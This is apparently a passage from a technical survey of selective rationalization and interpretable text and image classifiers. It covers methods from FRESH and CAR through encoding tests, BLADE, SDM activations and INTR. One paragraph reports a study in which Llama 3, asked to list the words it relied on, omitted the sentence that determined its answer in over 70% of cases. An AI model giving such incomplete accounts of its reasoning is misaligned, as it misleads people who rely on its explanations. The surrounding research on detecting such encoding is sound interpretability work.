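The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older designs. Both tended to keep either every word or none, so Jain and colleagues cut the selections to a fixed length at test time. They also did not tune the settings of the differentiable gates. Joint training can match FRESH, but it does so unreliably. On the film-review sentences, the REINFORCE selector's scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 over five random starts, while FRESH's best variants stayed between 0.80 and 0.82.

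### Evidence for each class

A review that praises a camera's lens and complains about its battery contains evidence for two classes, and a single rationale mixes them. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a model called CAR to find the evidence for each class separately, whether or not that class is correct.

For the class "positive", CAR trains one selector on positive reviews and another on negative reviews. Both learn to select words that could pass as evidence of a positive review. A third network, the discriminator, estimates from the selected words whether they came from a positive review. Training rewards both selectors when the discriminator predicts "positive", and rewards the discriminator when it is right. The class "negative" has its own selectors and discriminator.

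Suppose "superb" occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, while commas occur in 90% of both. If the selector for positive reviews picks commas, the selector for negative reviews can pick them just as often, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. If it picks "superb", the selector for negative reviews can pick the same word in only 5% of its reviews. With equal numbers of both kinds of review, the probability that "superb" came from a positive one is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%. The selector for positive reviews therefore does better by picking words that are more common in those reviews.

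Chang and colleagues prove a general version of this for texts treated as unordered sets of words, where each word occurs independently of the others within a class. Real text breaks this assumption whenever "not" changes the meaning of the next word.

In Amazon reviews that list pros and cons, 69–70% of the words CAR picked for the correct class came from the matching list, compared with 50–55% for a selector of the type Lei and colleagues designed. For the opposite class, CAR's precision was 72–76%. CAR can still pick words about the wrong aspect of a product. In one published example, where the task was to find signs that a beer looks bad, it picked a phrase about the beer's watery body, which the reviewer had written about how the beer felt in the mouth.

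### Agreement with human-marked words

Results on the beer reviews can be compared across research groups because several groups used the same sentence labels. The table shows precision for appearance and includes results from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019).

| Model | Training labels | Words kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE selector, original version | Ratings | 14% | 96.3% |
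| Differentiable gates | Ratings | 13% | 98.1% |
| REINFORCE selector, version by Yu and colleagues | Two classes | 10% | 86.1% |
| Full model by Yu and colleagues | Two classes | 10% | 85.7% |
| REINFORCE selector, version by Chang and colleagues | Two classes | 12% | 72.0% |
| CAR | Two classes | 12% | 76.2% |

The same basic design scores from 72% to 96%, a wider range than any difference between designs tested side by side. The labels explain part of this range. Yu and colleagues' version reached 90.1% when they trained it on ratings, and they suggest that ratings guide the selector better because they contain more detail than two classes. CAR's lead on appearance does not extend to smell, where it scored 50.3% against the REINFORCE selector's 70.5%.

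### How the right answer can come from the wrong words

A model can predict accurately from a few selected words even when those words don't contain the evidence for the class. Yu and colleagues describe a simple case in which the selector determines the class from the whole text, then keeps the first word for one class and the last word for the other.

| Review | Word kept | Its position | Prediction |
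|---|---|---|---|
| the acting was superb tonight | the | first | positive |
| the acting was dreadful tonight | tonight | last | negative |

The predictor only needs to answer "positive" if the kept word comes first and "negative" otherwise. Its predictions are right whenever the selector has classified the review correctly, whatever the kept word means. The prediction is still guaranteed to depend only on the kept word and its position, but a reader learns nothing about the acting from the rationale.

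Lei and colleagues' objective can even favour this arrangement. If the λ_2 term counts only switches between neighbouring words, keeping a single word at the edge of the review creates one switch, while keeping one in the middle creates two. With λ_2 twice as large as λ_1, the penalty is 3λ_1 for keeping only "the" at the edge and 5λ_1 for keeping only "superb" in the middle.

The predictor can use this code only if its input shows where each kept word stood, as it does when dropped words leave blanks. Without blanks, the selector can still signal the class through the words themselves. In an example from Chang and colleagues, it keeps a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. Commas may be equally common in both classes of review, but in the selected texts they appear with only one class. The selector has created a correlation that is absent from the original data, and the predictor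 learns it like any other.

### Checking the words left behind

Yu and colleagues call this problem degeneration. To prevent it, they add a complement predictor, which classifies the text from the words the selector dropped. Training penalises the selector unless the complement predictor does worse than the main predictor by a set margin. In the example above, the dropped words include "superb" and "dreadful", so the complement predictor would do well and the selector would have to change.

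They tested this remedy on a selector that was especially likely to degenerate, because it first classified the full text and then used that answer as an extra input when choosing words. The table shows accuracy on reviews cut down to the sentences about appearance, when the selector kept about eight words. A classifier that read everything was right 87.1% of the time.

| Selector | Accuracy from kept words | Accuracy from dropped words |
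|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Ordinary, with complement predictor | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Classifies first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Classifies first, with complement predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% |

Without the complement predictor, the selector that classifies first almost matches full-text accuracy. But the words it drops are nearly as informative as the full text, so the words it keeps probably include a code for the predicted label. For one negative review, its rationale contained a full stop, "looks" and two instances of "no". With the complement predictor, it selected "cloudy", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". Accuracy close to that of the full text is therefore weak evidence that a rationale is good, and may even be a warning sign if the rationale is very short.

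The complement predictor did not remove the problem completely. It was still right 73.6% of the time, far above chance. A code may have remained, or eight words may be too few to hold all the evidence in a review. A penalty for leaving informative words unselected cannot distinguish between these explanations.

FRESH reduces the selector's incentive to develop a code, because training doesn't reward the first classifier for helping the second. But the second classifier trains on the selected words, so it can still learn to use any pattern in the selection that happens to reveal the class. People who have never seen the selector's patterns provide a rough check. Jain and colleagues found that people shown unbroken spans chosen by FRESH named the right sentiment for 92% of film reviews and judged 69% of reading-comprehension answers correctly, compared with 84% and 65% for random spans of the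 same length. The FRESH spans clearly contain readable evidence, but almost any span of that length does in these tasks.

### Predictors trained on random selections

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X, an existing method with a jointly trained selector and predictor, to classify handwritten digits from a single pixel. It was right 96.0% of the time. The value of one pixel contains almost no information about which digit an image shows, but the selector can encode the digit in its choice of pixel. A 28×28 image has 784 positions, and ten are enough to distinguish ten digits.

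They also prove that this problem follows from the training objective when the input fully determines the class, there are no more classes than features, and every additional feature adds to the penalty. The best solution then keeps at most one feature per input, so better optimisation makes the problem worse.

Their test, EVAL-X, replaces the original predictor with one trained on random selections, which keep each feature with probability 0.5. Random selections don't depend on the class, so this predictor cannot learn a code. It learns how probable each class is given only the values of the kept features. In the example with the two reviews, it would treat "the" in first position as no evidence for either class.

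REAL-X uses the test as a training method. Its predictor learns only from randomly selected features, and its selector learns to keep features that let this predictor perform well. BASE-X, built for comparison, is trained the same way, except that its predictor learns from the features its selector keeps.

| Method, on handwritten digits | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
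| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE, another joint method | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so nearly all of L2X's accuracy came from the choice of pixel. The difference between BASE-X and REAL-X shows that using random selections in training accounts for most of the improvement. REAL-X still loses seven points under EVAL-X, perhaps because its selector exploits mistakes specific to its own predictor.

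EVAL-X also has to evaluate selections unlike those it trained on. Random masks keep about 392 of the 784 pixels and almost never keep just one, so its estimate from a single pixel is an extrapolation. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained for each subset of features and found similar results, but that check is impossible with many features.

### Omitting the feature that directs the choice

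A selector can also hide information while keeping features that matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. If a blood test for troponin suggests heart damage, an image of the heart is most useful for predicting whether the patient will die. If the test is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the blood test to choose the right image and then drop the test, so the reader never learns why the prediction uses a heart image for one patient and an X-ray for another.

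Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both this case and the simpler codes. Let v be the set of features the selector keeps and a their values. The selection encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

P(y | the kept features have values a, and the selector chose v) ≠ P(y | the kept features have values a)

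In other words, the fact that the selector chose these features says something about the class that their values do not.

They illustrate it with three fair coin flips, A, B and C, each 0 or 1. If C is 1, the label equals A with probability 0.9. If C is 0, the label equals B with probability 0.9. The selector shows A when C is 1 and B when C is 0. Suppose it shows that A is 1. Given only that A is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, because C is equally likely to be 0, in which case the label does not depend on A. Anyone who knows the selector's rule can infer that C is 1, even though C is hidden, and raise the probability to 0.9.

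Checking the dropped features does not reveal this. When the selector shows A, the dropped features are B and C, and neither helps predict the label without A. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR, a widely used test that retrains a classifier after masking the selected features, gives this selection its best possible score. Yu and colleagues' complement predictor relies on the same quantity, so it would accept the selection too. Separately, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) attributes ROAR's finding that many popular explanation methods are no better than random to an unrealistic assumption in the test.

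EVAL-X only partly solves this problem. It scores the selection using the 0.7, so a selection that hides C scores lower than one that also shows C. But if the selector may keep only one feature, hiding C scores at least as well as any selection that doesn't depend on a hidden feature. Always showing A, for example, gives an average probability based on a feature that is irrelevant half the time. Under a tight limit, a selector trained against EVAL-X will therefore learn to hide the feature that directs its choice.

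### A score that penalises encoding

Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, starts from EVAL-X and subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information about y in the fact that the selector chose v, given the values a)

The information term is zero exactly when the selection does not encode. Estimating it requires another network that predicts from the kept values whether the selector would have chosen those features, both with and without the label as an input.

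They compared the scores, where higher is better, on images made of four patches. A coloured patch on the left determined whether the label, "dog" or "cat", came from the top or bottom animal on the right.

| Patches kept | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the animal that decides | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom-right patch | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
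| A position that stands for the class | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that most resembles the predicted class | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Only the animal that decides | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

All three scores put the plain position code last. The encoding in the fourth row is harder to detect because the selector keeps a patch that does look like the predicted class, even if that patch had no part in deciding the label. For example, a selector could judge a film review negative from "not great" but keep "terrible", which described the writer's day. ROAR rates this selection as highly as the complete one, and EVAL-X scores it above always showing the same patch. Only STRIPE-X ranks both selections that don't encode above all three that do.

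REAL-X, the method designed to prevent encoding, failed this test when it could keep only one patch. On every image, it kept the animal that decided the label and left out the colour. It had earlier succeeded with such features in experiments that let it keep as many as it needed. Training the predictor on random selections thus removes arbitrary codes but not the incentive to omit a directing feature when few features can be kept.

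STRIPE-X has weaknesses too, because it depends on estimates from several trained networks and needs an α large enough for the penalty to outweigh any gain in prediction. Puli and colleagues set α to 20, so a small error in the estimated information causes a large error in the score.

The definition is also very broad. Suppose a selector keeps every opinion word in a review, and a reader sees only "superb". The selection counts as encoding because the reader can infer from the absence of other words that the review doesn't contain "dreadful", which they couldn't infer from the word "superb" alone. This does little harm if the reader knows the rule. The coin-flip selector is worse because its rule depends on something the reader cannot see, but the definition treats both cases alike.

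Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to explanations from Llama 3, a large language model. They gave the model short texts that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film. Some of the texts ended by telling the reader to swap the two. They asked the model to name the sentiment and list all the words it had relied on. In over 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

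### The same codes in image patches

These codes can also occur outside text. Jethani and colleagues trained selectors to keep square patches of chest X-rays and predictors to detect an enlarged heart, which about half of the X-rays showed. L2X's own predictor was right 75.0% of the time, close to the 78.0% of a network that received the whole image. When EVAL-X made the predictions from L2X's selections, accuracy fell to 54.0%, barely better than guessing. For BASE-X, it fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Two radiologists compared the methods' selections on 50 X-rays and almost always ranked REAL-X's first.

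The possible codes depend on what the classifier receives. TNet adds each region's position to its features, so position alone could signal the class. Saccader averages logits computed from the patches' content, which makes it hard to signal the class through position, but it could still make a choice like that of the bird feeder.

You et al. tested Sum-of-Parts by training a network to guess the class from the masks alone. This test detects position codes but can miss a hidden directing feature. In the coin-flip example, the mask reveals C, but C alone does not help predict the label, so a network given only the masks would do no better than chance even though the selection encodes C.

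## Max-pooling as hard attention over words

Max-pooling makes a hard selection without a separate selector. It passes on the size of each detector's largest response but not its position, so the position cannot encode the class. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (Schmaltz, 2019) builds a text classifier, BLADE, on this operation. BLADE traces each of these largest responses back to a word, which gives every word a score for or against each class. Most of the results below come from the version that Schmaltz (2021) published under the same title.

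### From filters to word scores

BLADE starts with one vector per word. A filter is a learned detector that slides along the sentence and produces a number, its response, at every position. A filter of width 1 reads one word's vector at a time, while a filter of width 3 reads three neighbouring vectors together. Max-pooling keeps each filter's largest response, or zero if all of them are negative. A linear layer then turns the surviving values into logits. If h_mj is the response of filter m at position j,

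g_m = max(0, h_m1, …, h_mN)

z_c = b_c + w_c1 g_1 + … + w_cM g_M

Here w_cm is the weight that class c gives to filter m, and b_c is a constant called the bias.

With width-1 filters, each positive g_m comes from a single word, so the term w_cm g_m belongs to that word. A word's contribution score for class c is the sum of its terms. The following invented example uses a classifier with three filters and no biases to detect whether "He go home" contains a grammatical error.

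| Filter | Strongest word | Response | Weight for "correct" | Weight for "error" | Error minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go | 2 | −1 | 1 | +4 |
| 2 | go | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | home | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The logit is 2 for "error" and −1 for "correct", a margin of 3, so the classifier predicts an error. The first two filters peaked at "go", and their terms give it a score of 4. "Home" scores −1, and "He" scores 0 because no filter peaked there. The three scores sum to the margin. BLADE marks a word as an error if its score is above zero, so it marks only "go".

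Removing "go" would not necessarily lower the margin by 4, its score, because the scores only divide up the calculation that took place. They leave out the smaller responses that max-pooling would pass on if "go" were removed. Suppose the first filter's second-largest response was 1.5, at "home", and the second filter responded only to "go". Without "go", max-pooling would pass on 1.5 for the first filter and 0 for the second. Even if the other words' vectors stayed the same, the margin would be 3 − 1 = 2, only 1 lower than before.

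Max-pooling also doesn't limit BLADE to a few words. It selects one word separately for each filter, and the main version has 1,000 filters, so together they may select every word in a sentence.

### When the word scores stop adding up

The word scores in the example add up exactly to the margin because the filters have width 1 and the biases are zero. A wider filter responds to several words at once, and BLADE gives each of them the full term. If the first filter had width 2 and peaked on "He go", both words would receive +4. The word scores would then be 4, 4 and −1, which add up to 7, but the margin would still be 3. BLADE would also mark "He" as an error.

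Biases cause a different discrepancy. The margin contains the difference between the two biases, β = b_error − b_correct, only once, but BLADE adds it to every word's score. With β = 0.5, the margin in the original example would be 3.5 and the word scores would be 0.5, 4.5 and −0.5, which add up to 4.5. "He" would now count as an error simply because no filter selected it. For a sentence of N words and filters that all have width Q, the general relation is

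sum of word scores = Q × (margin − β) + N × β

Listing the bias once, separately from the words, makes the sum exact again when the filters have width 1. An exact account of wider filters has to assign the score to the whole window, because any way of dividing it among the words is arbitrary.

The main version takes its word vectors from BERT, which splits some words into pieces. Schmaltz averages the pieces' scores to get one score per word, so the scores add up over pieces but not necessarily over words.

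### Finding grammatical errors from sentence labels

Testing whether the scores pick out the right words requires data in which those words are marked. In *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, Rei and Søgaard (2018) train a classifier only on labels for whole sentences, then test how well it labels individual words. "Zero-shot" means that training includes no word labels. One of their datasets, FCE, contains essays by English learners in which people marked the errors. About 15% of the words in its test set are errors.

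Rei and Søgaard used a recurrent network with a modified form of soft attention. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so one word can gain weight only if others lose it, but a sentence may contain several errors or none. They therefore gave each word an independent weight between 0 and 1 and treated weights above 0.5 as errors. The network rescaled these weights to sum to 1 only when it averaged the word vectors. For comparison, they measured how strongly the gradient at each word would push a sentence towards "correct", and marked words with unusually large values as errors.

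The table compares these methods with BLADE on FCE. The supervised network in the last row trained on word labels.

| Method | Sentence F1 | Word precision | Word recall | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark every word | 80.9 | 15.2 | 100 | 26.4 |
| Gradients | 85.1 | 29.5 | 16.1 | 20.8 |
| Soft attention | 85.1 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 28.3 |
| BLADE without BERT, widths 3 to 5 | 84.2 | 20.4 | 50.8 | 29.1 |
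| BLADE with BERT, widths 3 to 5 | 86.4 | 26.8 | 61.8 | 37.4 |
| BLADE with BERT, width 1 | 86.3 | 47.7 | 36.7 | 41.5 |
| Supervised recurrent network | not reported | 49.2 | 27.0 | 34.8 |

The best BLADE model beats soft attention by 13.2 points on words but only 1.2 on sentences. The two BERT versions of BLADE classify sentences equally well but differ by 4.1 points on words. Sentence-level accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a classifier can locate the evidence. Pandey and colleagues found the same with their nine-segment inputs.

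### How much of the gain comes from BERT

The 2018 methods did not use BERT, which was trained on 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text. Without BERT, BLADE's word F1 is 0.8 points above soft attention and 2.7 above marking every word, so max-pooling alone gives little advantage on this task. Adding BERT raises the score by 8.2 points, and switching to 1,000 width-1 filters adds another 4.1. The switch raised precision from 26.8 to 47.7 and lowered recall, as expected if the wide filters had been marking the neighbours of wrong words. Schmaltz did not report a width-1 version without BERT, so the effect of width on its own is unknown.

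A fairer comparison would give soft attention a transformer too. *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers* (Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei, 2021) combines soft attention with RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. Word F1 on FCE rose to 32.2, and a sharper form of attention raised it to 33.3. BLADE still leads by 8.2 points. Part of that gap may exist because Bujel and colleagues fine-tuned the base-sized RoBERTa, while BLADE used the large version of BERT with its weights fixed.

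Bujel and colleagues also found that a better encoder can make soft attention worse at finding the relevant words. On a dataset of scientific sentences that express uncertainty, the older recurrent network reached a word F1 of 72.4, but soft attention on RoBERTa reached only 8.5. In one sentence, it gave every word a weight of 0.99. They attribute the drop to RoBERTa's attention layers, which spread information about the sentence across all the word vectors before the final attention layer processes them.

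To fix this, they squared each weight before rescaling. Weights of 0.9 and 0.3 normally become shares of 0.75 and 0.25, but squaring them first makes the shares 0.9 and 0.1. This raised word F1 on the uncertainty dataset to 67.3 and had almost no effect on sentence-level performance. In the example sentence, "may" and "seems" kept weights of 0.99 and "not" got 0.94, while every other word fell to 0.15 or less. Sharper selection thus helps when the encoder has spread the evidence out, and max-pooling may help BLADE for the same reason.

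### The min-max loss

Sentence labels also imply something about the words. A correct sentence contains no errors, while an incorrect one contains at least one error and usually some correct words. Rei and Søgaard turned this into two extra training losses, which Schmaltz adapted to BLADE. If s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest word scores in a sentence, σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), and Y is 1 for a sentence with an error and 0 otherwise, the losses are

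L_min = −log(1 − σ(s_min))

L_max = −Y log σ(s_max) − (1 − Y) log(1 − σ(s_max))

L_min pushes the lowest score below zero in every sentence. L_max pushes the highest score above zero if the sentence contains an error and below zero if it does not. For "He go home", the lowest score is −1 and the highest is 4, so L_min is 0.31 and L_max is 0.02. If the sentence were labeled "correct", L_max would be 4.02, and training would lower the score of "go".

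Schmaltz fine-tuned the trained BLADE model with these losses. Precision rose from 47.7 to 54.9, but recall fell from 36.7 to 29.1 and word F1 from 41.5 to 38.0. Researchers studying grammatical errors usually report F0.5, which weights precision more heavily than recall because users dislike false alarms. F0.5 rose from 45.0 to 46.6. The fall in recall fits the form of the loss. In a sentence with three errors, a high score for one of them is enough to make L_max low, while in correct sentences L_max pushes down the score of the highest-scoring word.

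### The cost in accuracy

BLADE's final layer adds only about 2% more weights to BERT and doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. When Schmaltz trained BLADE on word labels, its F0.5 was 58.7, compared with 57.3 for the best earlier supervised model, which also used BERT. Schmaltz considers differences of up to two points within the noise for such models.

On film reviews, the fairest comparison uses the same small version of BERT for both models. A standard classifier, which fine-tuned all of BERT's weights, classified 93.2% of reviews correctly, while BLADE, which left those weights fixed, reached 91.8%. On a second set, in which people had edited the reviews to reverse their sentiment, the figures were 93.9% and 91.4%. Part of these gaps of 1.4 and 2.5 points may come from the fixed weights rather than BLADE's layer. With the large version of BERT, also fixed, BLADE reached 93.0% on the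 original reviews and 94.3% on the edited ones.

BLADE was much worse at finding the individual words responsible for a review's sentiment. Schmaltz counted a word as positive if the editors had changed it to make a positive review negative. After training on unedited reviews, BLADE's F0.5 for these words was 10.5, compared with 6.0 for random guessing. Using 245 reviews with word labels to choose a better threshold raised it to 26.2. This scoring is harsh, because marking a positive word that the editors left alone counts as a mistake. Still, the results show that the success on grammatical errors does not necessarily carry over to longer texts and other tasks.

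### Matching a word to its nearest training example

A word's score shows that it counted towards "error" but not why. Schmaltz proposed exemplar auditing, which looks for a similar case in the training data. With width-1 filters, each word has a list of 1,000 responses, one per filter:

r_j = (h_1j, h_2j, …, h_1000,j)

The method stores this list for every word in the training set, together with the word's sentence, its score and the sentence label. When BLADE marks a word in a new sentence, the method finds the stored word whose list is closest to the marked word's list in straight-line distance. Each stored list belongs to an actual word in a training sentence, unlike a prototype, which stands for a typical part of a class.

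In one test sentence, a learner wrote "some informations". The nearest training word was also "informations", in a sentence by another learner (distance 34.0). In "an answer at this question", BLADE marked "at", and the nearest match was the "at" in "reply at your question" (distance 63.3). A person can judge from such pairs whether the two cases are alike. Matches at small distances tended to have similar contexts.

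The match can also be used to check BLADE's predictions. Under one rule, BLADE marks a word only if it also marked the nearest stored word and that word came from a sentence labelled as containing an error. This raised precision from 47.7 to 56.8, lowered recall from 36.7 to 26.7, and raised F0.5 from 45.0 to 46.4. Precision also rose for the versions trained with the min-max loss or with word labels, but their F0.5 fell because the rule discarded too many correct detections.

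A close match only partly explains a word's score, because max-pooling also compares the word's responses, listed in r_j, with those of the other words in the sentence. In "He go home", "go" has the largest response to the first filter, 2. In a sentence where another word's response was 3, a "go" with the same list would receive nothing from that filter.

### Changing the database without retraining

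People can add examples to the database after training. To test this, Schmaltz added 2,000 correct sentences from news articles to the FCE test set. BLADE, trained only on learners' essays, marked many correct words in the news sentences as errors, which lowered its F0.5 from 45.0 to 23.8. The table shows the effect of adding 50,000 other news sentences to the training set, the database or both.

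| Training set | Database for the matching rule | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | None | 21.8 | 36.7 | 23.8 |
| Essays | Essays | 29.2 | 26.7 | 28.7 |
| Essays | Essays and news | 56.4 | 23.5 | 44.1 |
| Essays and news | None | 26.6 | 40.1 | 28.6 |
| Essays and news | Essays and news | 47.1 | 26.6 | 40.8 |

Adding the news to the database worked better than training on it. The best result was close to the 46.4 that the same rule achieved without any news in the test set. Training on the news may have worked less well because it greatly increased the share of correct sentences. Schmaltz did not test whether giving those sentences less weight in training would have solved this.

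The experiment favoured the method because every added news sentence was labelled "correct", so a word whose nearest match came from the news could never count as an error. This removes false alarms from correct news text, but it would also remove detections of real errors in news text, and the test contained no such errors. The method also cancelled some correct detections in the essays, and recall fell from 26.7 to 23.5. The rule can only cancel BLADE's detections, so adding to the database cannot make it find an error that BLADE missed.

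### Replacing the score with a vote of training words

Schmaltz went further and replaced BLADE's word scores with a weighted vote of the eight nearest training words:

new score = constant + Σ_k a_k (tanh(s_k) + γ Y_k)

Here s_k is BLADE's score for the stored word k, and tanh squeezes it to between −1 and 1. Y_k is 1 if that word's sentence contains an error and −1 otherwise. The weights a_k sum to 1 and are larger for closer words. The formula has only three learned numbers: the constant, γ and a setting for how quickly the weights fall with distance.

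For example, the calculation might use three neighbours instead of eight, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a constant of 0 and γ = 0.5. If the two closest words have strongly positive scores and come from sentences with errors, each contributes about 1.5 before weighting. If the third has a strongly negative score and comes from a correct sentence, it contributes about −1.5. The weighted total is about 0.75 + 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.9, so the new score also marks the word as an error, and a reader can look up all three sentences.

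The vote agreed with BLADE on 94.3% of the words in held-out sentences. This overstates their agreement, because both leave most words unmarked. With BLADE's marks as the answer key, the vote has an F0.5 of 76.4. The vote was no worse than BLADE at finding real errors, with an F0.5 of 47.0 on the test set compared with 45.0. The two disagreed more often on words where at least one of them was wrong, so disagreement can serve as a warning of a possible mistake.

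Distance to the nearest training word can also help identify unreliable predictions. On the test set with added news, Schmaltz accepted the vote only when the nearest training word was close, that word's sentence label agreed with the vote, and the total was far from zero. F0.5 rose from 26.3 to 67.4, but only 5% of the words still received a prediction. The database contained no news, so the method made few predictions on text unlike its training data.

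### What a word's score can explain

In "He go home", "go" is wrong only because the subject is "He"; it would be correct in "They go home". A classifier that uses width-1 filters and finds the error must therefore get the information about "He" through the vector for "go", which BERT computes from the whole sentence. "Go" still scores 4 and "He" scores 0. The scores show where the evidence entered BLADE's last layer, but not which words it came from.

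An analysis of the film reviews supports the same conclusion. Schmaltz trained BLADE to tell edited reviews from unedited ones, and it was right 79.6% of the time. In a sample with nearly equal numbers of each, "not" occurred 229 times in edited reviews and 217 times in unedited ones, so the word alone is weak evidence of editing. Yet "not" had the highest total score for editing of any word. Much of that score probably came from the surrounding text, which BERT had mixed into the word's vector. This kind of analysis can still be useful. Here it revealed that the editors' changes had left recognisable phrases, which are hard to notice when reading one review at a time.

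Fixing BERT's weights removes one source of misleading scores, because training on the class labels then cannot shift the evidence into an unrelated word's vector. Schmaltz leaves for future study whether BLADE behaves the same way if BERT is trained along with it.

In a footnote to the 2019 version, Schmaltz calls the approach "not suitable for model explainability in the formal sense" because different sets of weights can produce the same predictions, which makes it hard to read an explanation from any one set. He recommends BLADE for labelling words and extracting features, and exemplar auditing for studying the model and its data. The good results on FCE do not remove this limit, because agreement with words people have marked measures plausibility, as Bujel and colleagues point out. BLADE's faithfulness comes from the arithmetic of its last layer and does not extend to the rest of the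 network.

### Similarity-distance-magnitude activations

Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, kept the matching and dropped the hard attention over words. Schmaltz founded Reexpress AI, which develops this method. The method is for deciding when to trust a classifier built on a large language model. Softmax turns logits into probabilities without accounting for whether the input resembles the training data, so a classifier can be highly confident about an input unlike any it was trained on. The new SDM function supplements the logits with two measurements.

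A layer of 1,000 filters turns the language model's internal vector for a whole document into a shorter vector, from which a linear layer computes new logits z_c. The method then ranks the training documents by their distance from the new one. Similarity, q, counts how many of the nearest documents in a row the model classified correctly and in the same class as the new document. The count stops at the first one that fails. Distance, d, is close to 1 if the nearest training document is unusually close, and 0 if it is farther away than any in a set of held-out documents. The probability of class c is

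(2 + q)^(d z_c) / Σ_k (2 + q)^(d z_k)

With q = e − 2 ≈ 0.72 and d = 1, this is ordinary softmax. Suppose there are two classes with logits 1 and 0.

| Similarity q | Distance d | Probability of the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | Ordinary softmax | 73% |
| 0 | 1 | 67% |
| 98 | 1 | 99% |
| 98 | 0.1 | 61% |
| 98 | 0 | 50% |

The rows have the same logits and differ only in their support from the training data. A user can look up the documents that provide this support.

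Schmaltz used these probabilities to accept some predictions and reject the rest, aiming for at least 95% accuracy among those accepted. The classifiers in the table use Phi-3.5, a language model with 3.8 billion weights. In the first two tasks, the model judges the sentiment of film reviews and of tweets after training only on film reviews. In the third, it judges whether short statements are true, and the test statements differ somewhat from the training statements. The Bayesian method is an existing way to estimate uncertainty in a network's last layer. The shares in the table are approximate.

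| Test set | Softmax: accuracy / share accepted | Bayesian last layer | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99% / 84% | 99% / 82% | 99% / 68% |
| Tweets | 85% / 9% | 94% / 7% | 100% / under 2% |
| True or false statements | 87% / 41% | 88% / 38% | 100% / 12% |

On film reviews, SDM rejected more predictions than the other methods without being more accurate. On unfamiliar data, only SDM met the target, but it did so by rejecting almost all predictions. It accepted predictions for about 29 statements (12%), all of which were true, and accepted no predictions that a statement was false.

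With Mixtral, a larger language model, SDM rejected every statement at the 95% target. On tweets, it accepted about 2% with 95% accuracy, while the Bayesian method accepted about 12% with 96%. But only 79% of the Bayesian method's accepted "negative" predictions were right, while SDM's accuracy was about 95% for both classes.

SDM also keeps the updatable database. Adding labelled documents changes q and d, and therefore the confidence in a prediction, but it cannot change which class has the highest logit. SDM loses the word scores. In these experiments, each document's vector combined the average over all positions with the vector at the last position, so a user can see which training documents resemble a new one but not which words made them similar. Schmaltz suggests that restoring max-pooling over positions would bring back the word scores and might let the method accept more predictions.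 The obstacle is storage, because the method would have to keep a vector for every position in every long document.

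## Giving each class its own query

BLADE's filters pick the same words for every class, and only the last layer's weights differ between classes. INTR (for "interpretable transformer"), an image classifier by Paul and colleagues, instead gives each class its own learned vector, called a query, which determines how much each image patch counts for that class. Its last layer treats all classes alike. *Prompt-CAM* (Chowdhury, Paul and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to vision transformers that other groups had already trained. Both models are for fine-grained classification, which means telling apart similar classes such as bird species.

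### One scoring vector for all classes

The simplest version of INTR has a single attention step. A feature extractor turns the image into patch vectors x_1 to x_N. The model multiplies each one by two learned matrices to get a key, k_n = W_k x_n, and a value, v_n = W_v x_n. It compares the keys with the query q_c of class c to compute attention weights:

α_c[n] = exp(q_c·k_n / √D) / Σ_m exp(q_c·k_m / √D)

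Here D is the length of the vectors. The attention step returns the weighted average of the values, and the model multiplies this average by a vector w to get the logit. Because w is the same for every class, the logit is

z_c = w · Σ_n α_c[n] v_n = Σ_n s_n α_c[n], where s_n = w·v_n

The patch score s_n depends on the image but is the same for every class. Only the attention weights differ between classes, so the correct class can win only if its query puts more weight on high-scoring patches than the other queries do.

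In this invented example, an image has two patches and the model chooses between two classes.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch score s_n | 3 | 0 | |
| Attention of class A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Attention of class B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Softmax turns these logits into a probability of 89% for class A. If both queries had the same attention weights, the logits would be equal and the model would give both classes the same probability.

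The table also shows why an attention map alone can mislead. Most of class B's weight is on patch 2, but its whole logit comes from patch 1. Paul and colleagues display only the attention weights because they expect that the predicted class's attention should align with the patch scores. That reasoning doesn't cover the other classes, whose weights must also sum to 1 even when the image contains no evidence for them. Paul and colleagues interpret the other classes' maps as showing where the image resembles each class, but the formula supports this only for patches with high scores.

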